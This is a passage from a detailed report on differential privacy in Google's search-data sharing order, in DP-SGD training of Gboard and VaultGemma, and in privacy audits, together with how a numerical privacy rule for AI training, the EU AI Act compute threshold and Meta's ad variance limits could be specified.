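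The best evidence for checking terms separately comes from Francis and Dewes, who tried a similar method on searches from DuckDuckGo, a rival of Google. They also filtered out personal identifiers and uncommon words, and put users in groups of 1,000. The method removed less than 10% of English-language searches, and it caught every problematic query they had found by reading thousands of them. However, Dewes works for DuckDuckGo, which stands to benefit from Google's data. Searches that looked harmless to the reviewers might also mean more to someone who knows the person who made them.

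Many others in the dispute had a stake in it too. Desfontaines was a paid adviser to the Commission and had previously led Google's anonymisation consulting team. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation and confirmed paying several respondents to take part. Some criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest. TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative* reports that Brave, another rival search engine, thought the April draft did not protect users from identification. The independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik also called the draft inadequate for daily records on this scale, even with contracts.

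### Why the Commission did not use differential privacy

Desfontaines writes that a formal guarantee against any attacker would be "largely incompatible with achieving reasonable utility" for search data, so the team designed its measures around realistic attackers. Francis and Dewes also rejected differential privacy for this purpose. Based on PPC Land's description, neither of Google's proposals used it.

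The definition of differential privacy explains the difficulty. Suppose a procedure publishes only queries that somebody really typed, and let p_k be the probability that it publishes a query typed by k people. Nobody can publish a real query that nobody typed, so p₀ = 0. Each additional person can raise the probability only as far as the definition allows:

p_k ≤ e^ε · p_(k−1) + δ

For a query with a single author, this gives p₁ ≤ δ for any ε. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the value used for the census, the query would almost never appear. Since 80 to 90% of unique queries over 13 months have only one author, a differentially private release of real queries would lose nearly all of them.

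A larger ε helps only when several people type the same query:

| ε | People who typed the query | Highest possible chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 22 | 21% |
| 1 | 23 | 57% |
| 10 | 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 4 | Practically 100% |

At ε = 1, at least 23 people must therefore have entered a query for it to have a better-than-even chance of release, which is close to Google's threshold of 30. The table assumes that each person contributes only one query. Protecting everything a person searched for over a year would require more people per query or a larger ε. Google's threshold is not differentially private, because it involves no randomness, but it discards rare queries for a similar reason.

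A procedure could avoid this limit by generating artificial queries, as the Israeli ministry did with births. The Commission requires Google to provide an artificial dataset of up to 10 million queries, but only so that rivals can test the format before they buy. Rivals need real rare queries to find the web pages that their own search engines miss.

Francis and Dewes cite the census as a warning. They put its ε at around 40, presumably the total for several releases, since the redistricting file alone used 19.61. They say this gives almost no formal protection, even though census records are far simpler than searches. This is too harsh on the census, whose noise protected people much better in tests than its ε suggests. But their conclusion about search data is sound, because no choice of ε would preserve queries that only one person made. A general rule mandating differential privacy for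 every release of personal data would have prevented the sharing that Article 6(11) requires.

### Reviews and a court challenge

The Commission must evaluate the measures within two years and plans to review them every two years. It can also reopen the case at any time if important facts change, for example if independent testers find a new attack. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) specifically identifies the anonymisation measures as ones the Commission may amend. A poorly justified threshold is therefore less dangerous, since the Commission can replace 50 with a larger number. It cannot recall data that rivals have already received, though the contracts require them to delete each day's records after 13 months.

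On the day of the decision, Google objected that unfamiliar companies would see Europeans' private searches "without adequate anonymization of the data" (Fortune, 2026). On 29 September it challenged the order at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, arguing that the rules lack adequate safeguards and that users have neither been informed nor given their consent (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). Google also asked the court to suspend the order during the case, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court suspends the order, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027.

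## Language models trained with differential privacy

The Commission's team ruled out differential privacy for Google's search data because rivals needed the exact text of rare queries. A developer training a language model does not need the model to repeat any one person's text, so limiting each text's influence does less damage. Google has published details of how it used differential privacy to train the small models that suggest words on its phone keyboard and VaultGemma, a general-purpose model it released in September 2025.

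### How DP-SGD works

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In ordinary training, a computer calculates a gradient for each text sequence in a batch. The gradient is a list of small parameter changes that would improve the model's predictions for that sequence. The computer averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters and repeats the process with new batches. A sequence with unusual content can have a large gradient and leave a recognisable trace in the model.

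DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent, limits that trace. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, set out the procedure:

1. The program draws a batch at random, giving every sequence the same small chance of selection.
2. It calculates each sequence's gradient separately and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
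3. It combines the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the result for every parameter. The noise is proportional to C times a chosen number σ, the noise multiplier.
4. It updates the model and repeats the process.

A separate calculation tracks the privacy loss over all the updates and converts the total into ε for a chosen δ. Clipping ensures that no sequence can change the sum of the gradients by more than C. This fixes the sensitivity, as the rule that one patient changes a count by at most 1 did for the clinic. The finished parameters depend on the data only through noisy sums, so the developer can publish them without using more of the privacy budget.

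### Why the noise is expensive

VaultGemma's settings show why training with differential privacy needs large batches, and therefore more computing power. The model has a billion parameters and σ was 0.614, so the noise added to each parameter's gradient sum had a standard deviation of 0.614 C. The total noise has a length of about 0.614 C × √1,000,000,000, or 19,400 C. A batch of 1,000 sequences could contribute at most 1,000 C, even if every gradient pointed the same way, so the noise would be at least 19 times as large.

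Google trained VaultGemma using about 518,000 sequences for each of 100,000 updates. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), this took 2,048 specialised chips, which worked through 64 smaller batches before each update. In the accompanying blog post, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy. They also found that raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computing power or data.

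Choosing batches at random greatly reduces the amount of noise needed. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch. If an attacker knew that a sequence was in a particular batch, that update alone would have an ε of about 12, by the formula that converts ρ to ε. Because the attacker does not know which batches contain the sequence, the whole run of 100,000 updates has an ε of 2.

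Training with differential privacy reduces accuracy in two ways. Clipping shrinks the largest gradients, which often come from unusual text, and the noise obscures patterns that appear in only a few sequences, so the model mainly learns patterns that many sequences share.

### Google's keyboard models

The next-word models in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, have only a few million parameters. Google trains them with federated learning, in which each phone calculates an update from what its user types and sends only that update to a server.

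The server limits the size of each phone's whole update and adds noise to it, rather than doing this to each sentence's gradient, so the guarantee covers everything that one phone contributed. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) contrasts this with the more common example-level protection, which covers the effect of only one training example.

A phone helps train Gboard's language models only when it is charging and on an unmetered network, so Google cannot choose phones at random. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes DP-FTRL, a method that does not require random selection. It adds noise to the running total of the phones' updates and limits how often the same phone can take part. Most models used at least 6,500 phones per round with a noise multiplier of 7, and each phone had to wait between two and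 six days before taking part again.

The first Gboard language model with a formal differential privacy guarantee, for Spanish in Spain, had ε = 8.9 in 2022. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The model with the lowest ε was for Portuguese in Brazil, where more than 12,000 phones took part in each training round and no phone took part in more than two of the 2,000 rounds. A similar design would be impossible in a country with fewer users, because the same phones would have to take part more often. In July 2025, *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) announced that every Gboard language model in use that had learned from user data now had a guarantee.

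Differential privacy reduced accuracy only slightly here. In tests with users, people accepted between 3% and 8% more suggestions from five European next-word models than from the simpler models they replaced. In US English, people accepted 0.39% fewer suggestions than with the previous neural model, which had no privacy guarantee. Word suggestion is an easy case, because millions of people type the same common phrases.

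The guarantee is close to person-level, but someone who types on two phones counts as two units. Xu and colleagues also leave the privacy loss from a "modest amount" of tuning out of their totals, whereas Israel's ministry counted the loss from its tests. Privacy loss also adds up across successive models. Google lowered the Spanish model's ε from 8.9 to 5.37 and then to 3.42, so anyone whose phone helped to train all three versions has a combined ε of up to 17.69.

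### What VaultGemma can do

VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google released the parameters, so anyone can test it. The table compares its percentage of correct answers on four standard tests with those of a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
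|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | No figure |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts the gap at about five years of progress. The largest loss is on trivia, which requires facts that may appear in few documents. Newer training methods explain some of the difference from Gemma 3, but VaultGemma was also less accurate than Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked both models to write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.3% for Gemma 2. On AI topics, the figures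 were 43.2% and 49.4%.

A privately trained model also tends to state something false instead of leaving out what it did not learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that training with noise spreads the model's predictions over more words, so wrong ones become more likely. In a small experiment, they taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. Noise does less harm with a much larger dataset, which is why VaultGemma can know some facts at ε = 2, but a hospital with a few thousand records would be closer to the experiment.

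### Fifty sequences from one person

A person whose writing fills 50 sequences, about 38,000 words, has a much weaker guarantee than ε = 2. As with any record-level guarantee, ε grows in proportion to the number of sequences. δ grows much faster, because each extra sequence multiplies the δ from the earlier ones by e^ε and adds another δ. For k sequences this gives

ε for k sequences = k · ε

δ for k sequences = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

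| Sequences | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0000000009 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 or more | 26 or more | Above 1, so no guarantee |

For a person with 50 sequences in the training data, ε is 100 and the formula for δ gives a number far above 1, so the published guarantee sets no limit on what the model reveals about them.

The row for seven sequences can apply even to someone who wrote one short post, because VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and Google counted each copy as a separate unit. In the worst case, an attacker who starts with a 1% belief about the author could reach 6.9% if the mixture includes one copy of the post, and more than 99.9% if it includes seven.

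These are worst cases for any procedure with the stated ε and δ. The actual protection for 50 sequences is probably much better, since they would mostly fall in different batches, and a calculation designed for DP-SGD could prove part of that improvement. Google published only the figure for a single sequence.

The same arithmetic applies to a secret that other people repeat. If 50 websites report a man's illness, his name and diagnosis may appear in 50 sequences. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma will generally be able to provide information that many sequences contain. Person-level protection doesn't solve this either. If 20 friends type about a woman's pregnancy on their phones, the Brazilian keyboard model's ε of 0.994 becomes 19.88 for that secret.

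Hannah Brown and colleagues made this objection in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). They argued that private information in language has no clear boundaries, because several people can hold the same secret and whether sharing it is harmful depends on the context. They concluded that developers should train language models only on text written for public use. The keyboard models show that there is a workable unit of protection when text comes from a known device, and Sinha and McKenna agree that person-level protection is better where developers can match data to users. Developers can't reliably do that for most web pages, so Brown and colleagues are right about models like VaultGemma. Their objection about shared secrets also applies to the keyboard models.

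### What outsiders extracted from VaultGemma

Google tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million samples from that data and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorisation in VaultGemma but found some in every ordinary Gemma model.

That test drew samples at random, so most of them probably appeared only once. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead used about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. They excluded passages that were trivial to complete.

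| Model | Passages reproduced exactly, one attempt |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% |

With five attempts, VaultGemma's reproduction rate rose to 9.8%, about 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's. This is a modest reduction for such a resource-intensive method. The results are consistent with Google's guarantee, which is weakest for repeated text. They also do not show that VaultGemma leaks secrets, because much repeated text is already widely known.

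Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for contact details 200 times, using common first names. In two cases the answer matched a real person. They could not check whether those details were in the model's training data, and they do not treat the matches as proof of memorisation.

### Auditing a trained model

The amount a training method actually leaks lies between two bounds. A proof gives the upper bound, if the software implements the method correctly, and a privacy audit gives the lower bound by measuring how much a particular attack extracts.

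Auditors usually plant examples, known as canaries, and then use membership inference to detect them. Mitchell and colleagues describe an audit of a model fine-tuned on emails, meaning trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset:

1. A language model writes 6,000 unusual but plausible emails.
2. The auditor adds 3,000 of them to the training data and keeps the other 3,000 out.
3. After training, the auditor measures how much more likely the model has become to produce each email than it was before.
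4. The auditor flags emails with a large increase and compares how often this catches planted emails with how often it wrongly flags the others.

If the test flags 300 planted emails and 30 of the others, the ratio is 10. With δ close to zero, ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3, before any allowance for chance. An audit of this size cannot prove a large leak, because even perfect detection with no false alarms among 3,000 emails could show only that ε is at least about 6.9, by the same reasoning as in the Israeli example. Auditors can also plant the same email several times to test how well the model protects a secret that a group shares.

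Early audits trained a model repeatedly, with and without a planted example. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes the switch to planting many examples in one training run, which made audits practical for large models.

Audits with ordinary planted examples often find much less leakage than the proof allows. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), auditors planted random images in the training data of an image classifier and measured these values, averaged over five runs:

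| Proved ε | Measured ε, trained from scratch | Measured ε, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.170 | 0.323 |
| 6 | 0.134 | 0.322 |
| 8 | 0.148 | 0.477 |

Low audit results do not establish that a model with a proved ε of 8 is as private as one with an ε below 0.5, because canaries designed to be easy to detect produced higher estimates of ε. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best audits come within about 30% of the proved bound in a broad range of settings. Some of these audits give the attacker unrealistic control over training, though others use only the final model.

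Modi and colleagues also added a filter to DP-SGD that uses the partly trained model to remove training examples that look out of place, including most of those planted for the audit. The measured ε fell to about zero with little loss of accuracy, while the proved ε stayed the same. They acknowledge that either the filtered method leaks less than theory predicts or the audits miss some of the leakage. A low audit result is therefore much weaker evidence of privacy than a low proved ε, since a developer can lower the audit result by removing the kind of example the auditor plants.

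### Errors in the software

Audits are better at catching mistakes than at certifying safety. If a programmer training VaultGemma had mistakenly divided the noise by the batch size twice, the noise would have been about 518,000 times too small. The model would have performed better than expected, its documentation would still have listed ε = 2, and an audit might have been the only way to find the error.

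Such mistakes occur in practice. A 2026 post on Desfontaines's blog, *Ted is writing things*, reported that a new auditing method had found "a bunch of bugs" in differential privacy libraries. Other posts describe privacy failures that arise when a program converts an infinite value to a whole number or passes data between programming languages. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, explains that the parts of a private training program must fit together closely, while many training libraries keep them separate, which makes correct code hard to write and audit.

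A model's privacy guarantee depends partly on how the training program selects batches. VaultGemma's engineers first loaded the data in uniform batches, then switched to random selection to get the best guarantee with the least noise. If they had calculated ε for random selection but kept the old loader, the reported ε of 2 would have been unproven.

Outsiders usually have to trust the developer on such points. In October 2026 Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a training system with guarantees that outsiders can verify. It moves much of the computation from phones to servers, which Google says improves speed and accuracy. If it works as described, a regulator could check how a model learned from people's data without attacking the model.

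### Reporting one number

Developers usually report a single pair of values for ε and δ, which can badly misrepresent how well the data is protected. Kulynych gives an example with Gaussian noise in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, a 2026 guest post on Desfontaines's blog. A procedure with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵ is less private than one with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹, despite its lower ε.

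Kulynych recommends Gaussian differential privacy, which measures privacy with one number, μ (mu). If a procedure has a guarantee of μ, membership inference is at least as hard as telling from a single value whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. At μ = 0 the curves are identical, so an attacker can only guess.

One DP-SGD run in the post has ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ and μ = 1.57. An attacker who accepts 1% false alarms must set the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of values from the first curve exceed. About 22% of values from the second curve exceed it, so the attacker detects at most 22% of the sequences in the data. The limit would be almost 100% if it were calculated from the reported ε and δ alone.

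The new measure is also more useful for people with several sequences, because μ grows in proportion to their number. If μ is 0.1 for one sequence, it is 1 for ten, and the same attacker detects at most about 9% of people with ten sequences.

In the position paper *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) make the same case. Gaussian DP suits DP-SGD but represents some other methods, such as randomised response, poorly. Like Terada and colleagues' equivalent ε, it describes an attacker's success more accurately but does not determine how much success is acceptable.

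### Public text may still be personal

Google trains the keyboard models on public web pages before training them on user data. In one case this saved about 1,000 rounds of training, which strengthened the privacy guarantee. Xu and Zhang treat web data, and models trained on it, as public information, though they apply extra safeguards against leaks.

Public web pages contain addresses, court reports and photo captions that name private people, and the European test for an anonymous model covers everyone in the training data. Cyffers gives the example of a person's contact details in a patent, which few people would mind until a language model used them in targeted advertising. The VaultGemma team warns that fine-tuning with differential privacy cannot erase what a model memorised earlier, so calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

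Typed messages are usually more sensitive than published pages, so it is reasonable for a developer with limited computing power to protect the messages first, provided it states which data the guarantee covers. A developer can also protect the initial training, as Google did with VaultGemma, but the model becomes much less accurate. Google still built VaultGemma's vocabulary without differential privacy.

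### Would filtering be enough?

Developers have easier ways to reduce leakage, such as deleting duplicates and personal details from the training data and restricting access to the model. In April 2026 OpenAI released a small model that finds and masks personal information in text, which any developer can run on their data before training. Gemma models trained without differential privacy have also memorised less with each generation, because Google has changed how it trains them.

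Diwan and colleagues point out that ordinary language models almost never reproduce a sequence that appeared only once in their training data. This weakens the case for sequence-level protection of web text, because the guarantee is strongest for those sequences and weakest for repeated text, which the models do reproduce.

However, filters detect details such as names and phone numbers, so they can miss a story that a neighbour would recognise. Even if testers cannot extract a text, membership inference or an attack that nobody has tried might still succeed. Developers can combine the methods, as Google did when it filtered VaultGemma's data.

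Another objection is that DP-SGD protects against attackers who have the model's parameters, while most users of a commercial model see only its answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that developers who use DP-SGD therefore accept its drawbacks for protection they do not need. The objection is reasonable for a model that stays on a company's servers, as long as nobody steals it. It does not apply to VaultGemma, whose parameters are public, or to keyboard models that run on people's phones.

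The case for differential privacy is stronger for fine-tuning, where a developer adapts an existing model to a small set of customer emails or medical notes. The model can memorise individual examples, and the developer often knows whose record is whose. Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters with differential privacy for internal use, according to *JAX-Privacy*. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presents a method for companies to do the same with their own data, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the approach to a code-completion model. VaultGemma appears to be the largest released language model trained from scratch with differential privacy.

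## What a numerical privacy rule for AI training would have to specify

Fine-tuning on medical notes is one of the strongest cases for training a language model with differential privacy, so it is a fair test of whether a legal limit on ε could work. A regulator would have to draft that limit without a precedent, because even the closest official documents do not set one. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models and its 2026 draft on anonymisation give no value of ε, and NIST's guide discusses values without requiring any.

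### A rule in one sentence

Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes an existing language model to draft discharge letters, using the notes of a million patients, about 30 million notes of 500 tokens each. Other hospitals will receive the model's parameters, so people outside the group can attack it. The rule reads "ε must not exceed 3".

On a generous reading, the sentence gives patients real protection. An attacker who would otherwise put the chance that a patient has HIV at 1% could raise that estimate to at most 17%. But the sentence leaves so much unspecified that the group can comply while protecting patients far less. The table shows the effect on one patient, a woman with kidney disease who has 60 notes.

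| How the group arrives at ε = 3 | What the woman can rely on |
|---|---|
| It protects one note at a time | ε = 180, with a δ so large that there is no guarantee |
| It sets δ at 1 in 100 | ε = 5.9 if δ is one in a billion |
| It makes 20 trial runs, publishes the best model and counts only that run | ε of up to 60, by simple addition |
| It releases a new model every month | ε = 11.3 after one year and 28.5 after five |
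| It trains on the notes without noise, then again with noise, and counts only the second stage | No guarantee |

The second and fourth rows are calculated with the formula that converts ρ to ε, with each training run treated as a single release with Gaussian noise. An ε of 3 at δ = 1/100 corresponds to ρ = 0.374, which converts to ε = 5.9 at δ = 10⁻⁹. In the fourth row, each monthly model has ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁹, or ρ = 0.101. The total ρ is 1.22 for twelve models and 6.08 for sixty.

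The group could do most of this without being dishonest. For example, VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time, and Google's privacy totals for its keyboard leave out some of the tuning.

### The missing terms

The rule should first name the privacy unit, meaning the person or record that the guarantee protects. A hospital training a model on medical notes can use the patient as the unit because every note carries a patient number. It would probably have to cap the number of notes per patient. A cap of 20 would discard 40 notes from a patient who has 60, so the model would miss most of what doctors wrote about the people who are ill most often. The guarantee would also not cover information about a patient that appears in someone else's notes, such as a daughter's notes recording that her father has Huntington's disease.

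The rule also needs a maximum δ, because specialists do not agree on one. Two of the 12 experts whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed suggested the formulas 1/√n and 1/(n · log n), where n is the number of people. For a million patients, the first gives one in a thousand and the second about seven in 100 million. The first would allow about 1,000 complete patient files, chosen at random, to be published. With δ at one in a billion, the chance of exposing even one patient this way is at most one in a thousand.

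The rule also has to specify how to calculate ε, including whether to compare datasets by removing a patient or by replacing one, since replacing one can double ε. It could also prescribe a method for adding up privacy losses over thousands of updates. It may be better to let the group choose the method but require it to publish the noise multiplier, the chance that a patient is in any one batch and the number of updates, so that anyone could recalculate ε.

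With a better accounting method, a developer can often prove a lower ε for the same amount of noise, then reduce the noise and still meet the limit. The worst case stays at ε = 3, but actual leakage can move closer to it even though the rule has not changed.

The rule also has to list which training stages count toward the privacy limit. The safest choice is to count every step that reads the notes, including trial runs, the decision about when to stop training and the final tests. But testing and selection can use up much of the limit. In the Israeli birth release, more than half of ε came from testing and choosing a table. A separate allowance for tests would remove the temptation to skip them. The group should also have to declare whether the original model, or an earlier version of it, had already been trained on the same patients' data.

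The limit has to cover all the versions released over a period, not only each one, because other hospitals keep copies of the old versions. Keeping the five-year total at 3 would take up to eight times as much noise in each model if the group retrained monthly, and up to 2.2 times as much if it retrained yearly. The group would therefore have a reason to release fewer versions. That seems reasonable for a tool that writes letters, but it would be harder to accept for a model that has to keep up with a new disease.

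Someone outside the group also has to check the claim, because nobody can determine ε by inspecting a finished model. An audit with planted notes can expose a large error but cannot confirm the claimed value of 3. The rule also needs a date by which the regulator must reconsider the number, like the two-year review in the Commission's order on Google's search data.

A rule with these terms might read as follows. The combined ε of all models released in any five-year period must not exceed 3 at δ = 10⁻⁹. The calculation must cover the effect of removing all notes filed under one patient and count every step that uses those notes. The developer must publish its noise settings and give an independent body access to its code and training logs. The regulator must review the limits on ε and δ every two years.

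### Who has to prove what

The same limit can have very different effects depending on how the law uses it. The law could forbid any model that exceeds the limit, or only reward developers who stay below it. A regulator could also set no fixed ε and rely instead on disclosure, attack tests or an expert's judgement.

| Form of rule | What the hospital group has to prove, and to whom | Closest use or proposal |
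|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on ε | To the regulator, that ε is within the limit; otherwise it may not release the model | The Israeli birth project's own limit of 10 |
| Safe harbour | The same, but only if it wants the exemption | HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, which has no ε |
| Duty to publish | To the public, what its parameters are, though not that they are safe | The Epsilon Registry proposed in 2019 |
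| Limit on attack success | To the regulator, that known attacks rarely work | The drug regulators' 0.09, which companies calculate from group sizes |
| Expert certification | To an expert, that the risk is small enough | HIPAA's Expert Determination |

A ceiling is the only one of the five that would require every developer to give a guarantee against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But one number cannot suit every use. One expert told Dibia and colleagues that anything above 1 or 2 was too much for simple data, but that up to 20 might be acceptable for data with many dimensions. Text has a great many dimensions. This objection seems decisive against a single ceiling for all AI training, but it is much weaker against a ceiling for one kind of project, such as models that hospitals fine-tune on patients' notes and then share.

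Developers would have more reason to welcome a safe harbour. Differential privacy reduces accuracy and requires more computing power, and developers who use it now gain little legal certainty. A safe harbour would give them that certainty, while leaving other methods open to developers who could not meet the limit. CIPL, the industry-funded think tank, wants a similar approach, in which whether data are anonymous would depend on technical measures. But a model that counts as anonymous is outside the GDPR, so if a regulator mistakenly set too generous a limit, patients would lose their rights over the model.

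A duty to publish avoids that risk because it exempts nobody, and experts already agree on most of what a developer should disclose. One expert told Dibia and colleagues that having to name the unit would make companies admit when "user-level" protection covers only a device. But a developer could still publish an ε of 50, and patients would struggle to act on the disclosure, since few choose a hospital by its privacy parameters. Some of the experts worried that readers would compare the numbers and draw the wrong conclusions, and that companies would use published accuracy figures to justify weaker protection.

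A limit on attack success comes closest to the test in privacy law, which is whether someone could identify a person. It would also apply to models trained without differential privacy. Suppose the rule allows an attack to detect at most 10% of the patients in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of other people. One of the interviewed experts regarded detection rates of 10% to 30% as strong protection. If an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were patients, the attack flags 10 patients and 99 others, so about 9% of the people flagged were patients. If half of the 10,000 were patients, it flags 500 patients and 50 others, and the share rises to 91%. The rule would therefore have to specify whom the attacker is testing. It would also share the weaknesses of privacy audits, which cover only the attacks that somebody tried.

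Expert certification could deal with such details case by case. An expert might accept a higher ε for blood-pressure readings than for psychiatric notes, and could ask how many people will have the model. But the developer normally chooses and pays the expert. The answers Dibia and colleagues collected ranged from 0.001 to 20, which suggests that a developer who disliked one expert's view of ε could find another expert who disagreed.

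### The EU's compute threshold

Two numerical rules for AI systems already exist, though neither concerns privacy. One is in the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a substitute. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to the law firm Freshfields.

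The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not belong in the group, but it has to supply the evidence, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include restricting access to a model and fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

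A count of operations is much easier to regulate than ε because it means roughly the same thing at every company, and a developer can work it out from its own records. Crossing the threshold also leads to more scrutiny rather than a ban, so the number doesn't have to be precise.

The AI Act's burden of proof would not work well for privacy. Under the Act, the developer has to rebut the presumption and also has the evidence about its model. A safe harbour for low values of ε would instead create a presumption in the developer's favour, and a regulator or patient would have to rebut it without the code, the training logs or the data. Unless the rule also required developers to open those records, the presumption would be almost impossible to challenge.

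The Commission also had to decide which training counts when one company modifies another's model. Its guidelines treat the modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the hospital group's model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, one pass over the 15 billion tokens in the patients' notes would use about a thousandth of the original compute, so a privacy rule that used the same test would exempt the training on those notes.

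The threshold quickly became outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to a change. It has the power to revise the threshold but had no deadline for using it.

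### Variance limits for Meta's housing ads

The other rule comes from a discrimination lawsuit. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its system for choosing who sees an ad relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex when it delivered housing ads. According to the department's summary of the case, Meta settled, paying a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreeing to build a Variance Reduction System.

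Variance here measures the gap between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did. For each group, Meta compares the group's share of all recent ad views among people the advertiser targeted with its share of the views of this ad. It adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

variance = ½ · Σ |share of possible views − share of actual views|

If men and women each account for 50% of the possible views, but women get 62% of the actual ones, the variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12), or 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of all views from women to men to close the gap. When the variance is too high, the system changes Meta's bids on the advertiser's behalf so that the ad appears more often to the group that is getting too few views.

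In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice and Meta agreed on targets for the share of ads that had to stay within 10% and within 5%, rising in stages. The department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives the timetable, with court oversight until 27 June 2026. The table shows targets and results as percentages of ads with more than 1,000 views. The figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its 2024 report, each covering May to August.

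| Variance limit | 2023 target | 2023 result | 2024 target | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 87.2 | 94.5 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Sex, 5% | 79.1 | 89.1 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Estimated race, 10% | 76.1 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Estimated race, 5% | 57.5 | 61.6 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Meta passed every test, but its 2023 results already met all four of the 2024 targets, and its two race results were within a percentage point of their targets. The parties had probably based the final targets on what they expected the system to achieve, much as the Census Bureau derived its ε from the accuracy it wanted. The targets also set no limit for ads that fell outside them, so in 2024 the variance by race could be any size for 19% of the ads.

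The wording also left gaps like those in "ε must not exceed 3". Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that the targets count views, not people, so Meta could comply by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few users. An ad with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could concentrate on small advertisers. Variance also falls if the better-served group sees the ad less and nobody sees it more. When they ran pairs of identical ads with and without the system, it reduced variance, but the ads run with it reached fewer people for the same money. They do not show that Meta exploited the other gaps.

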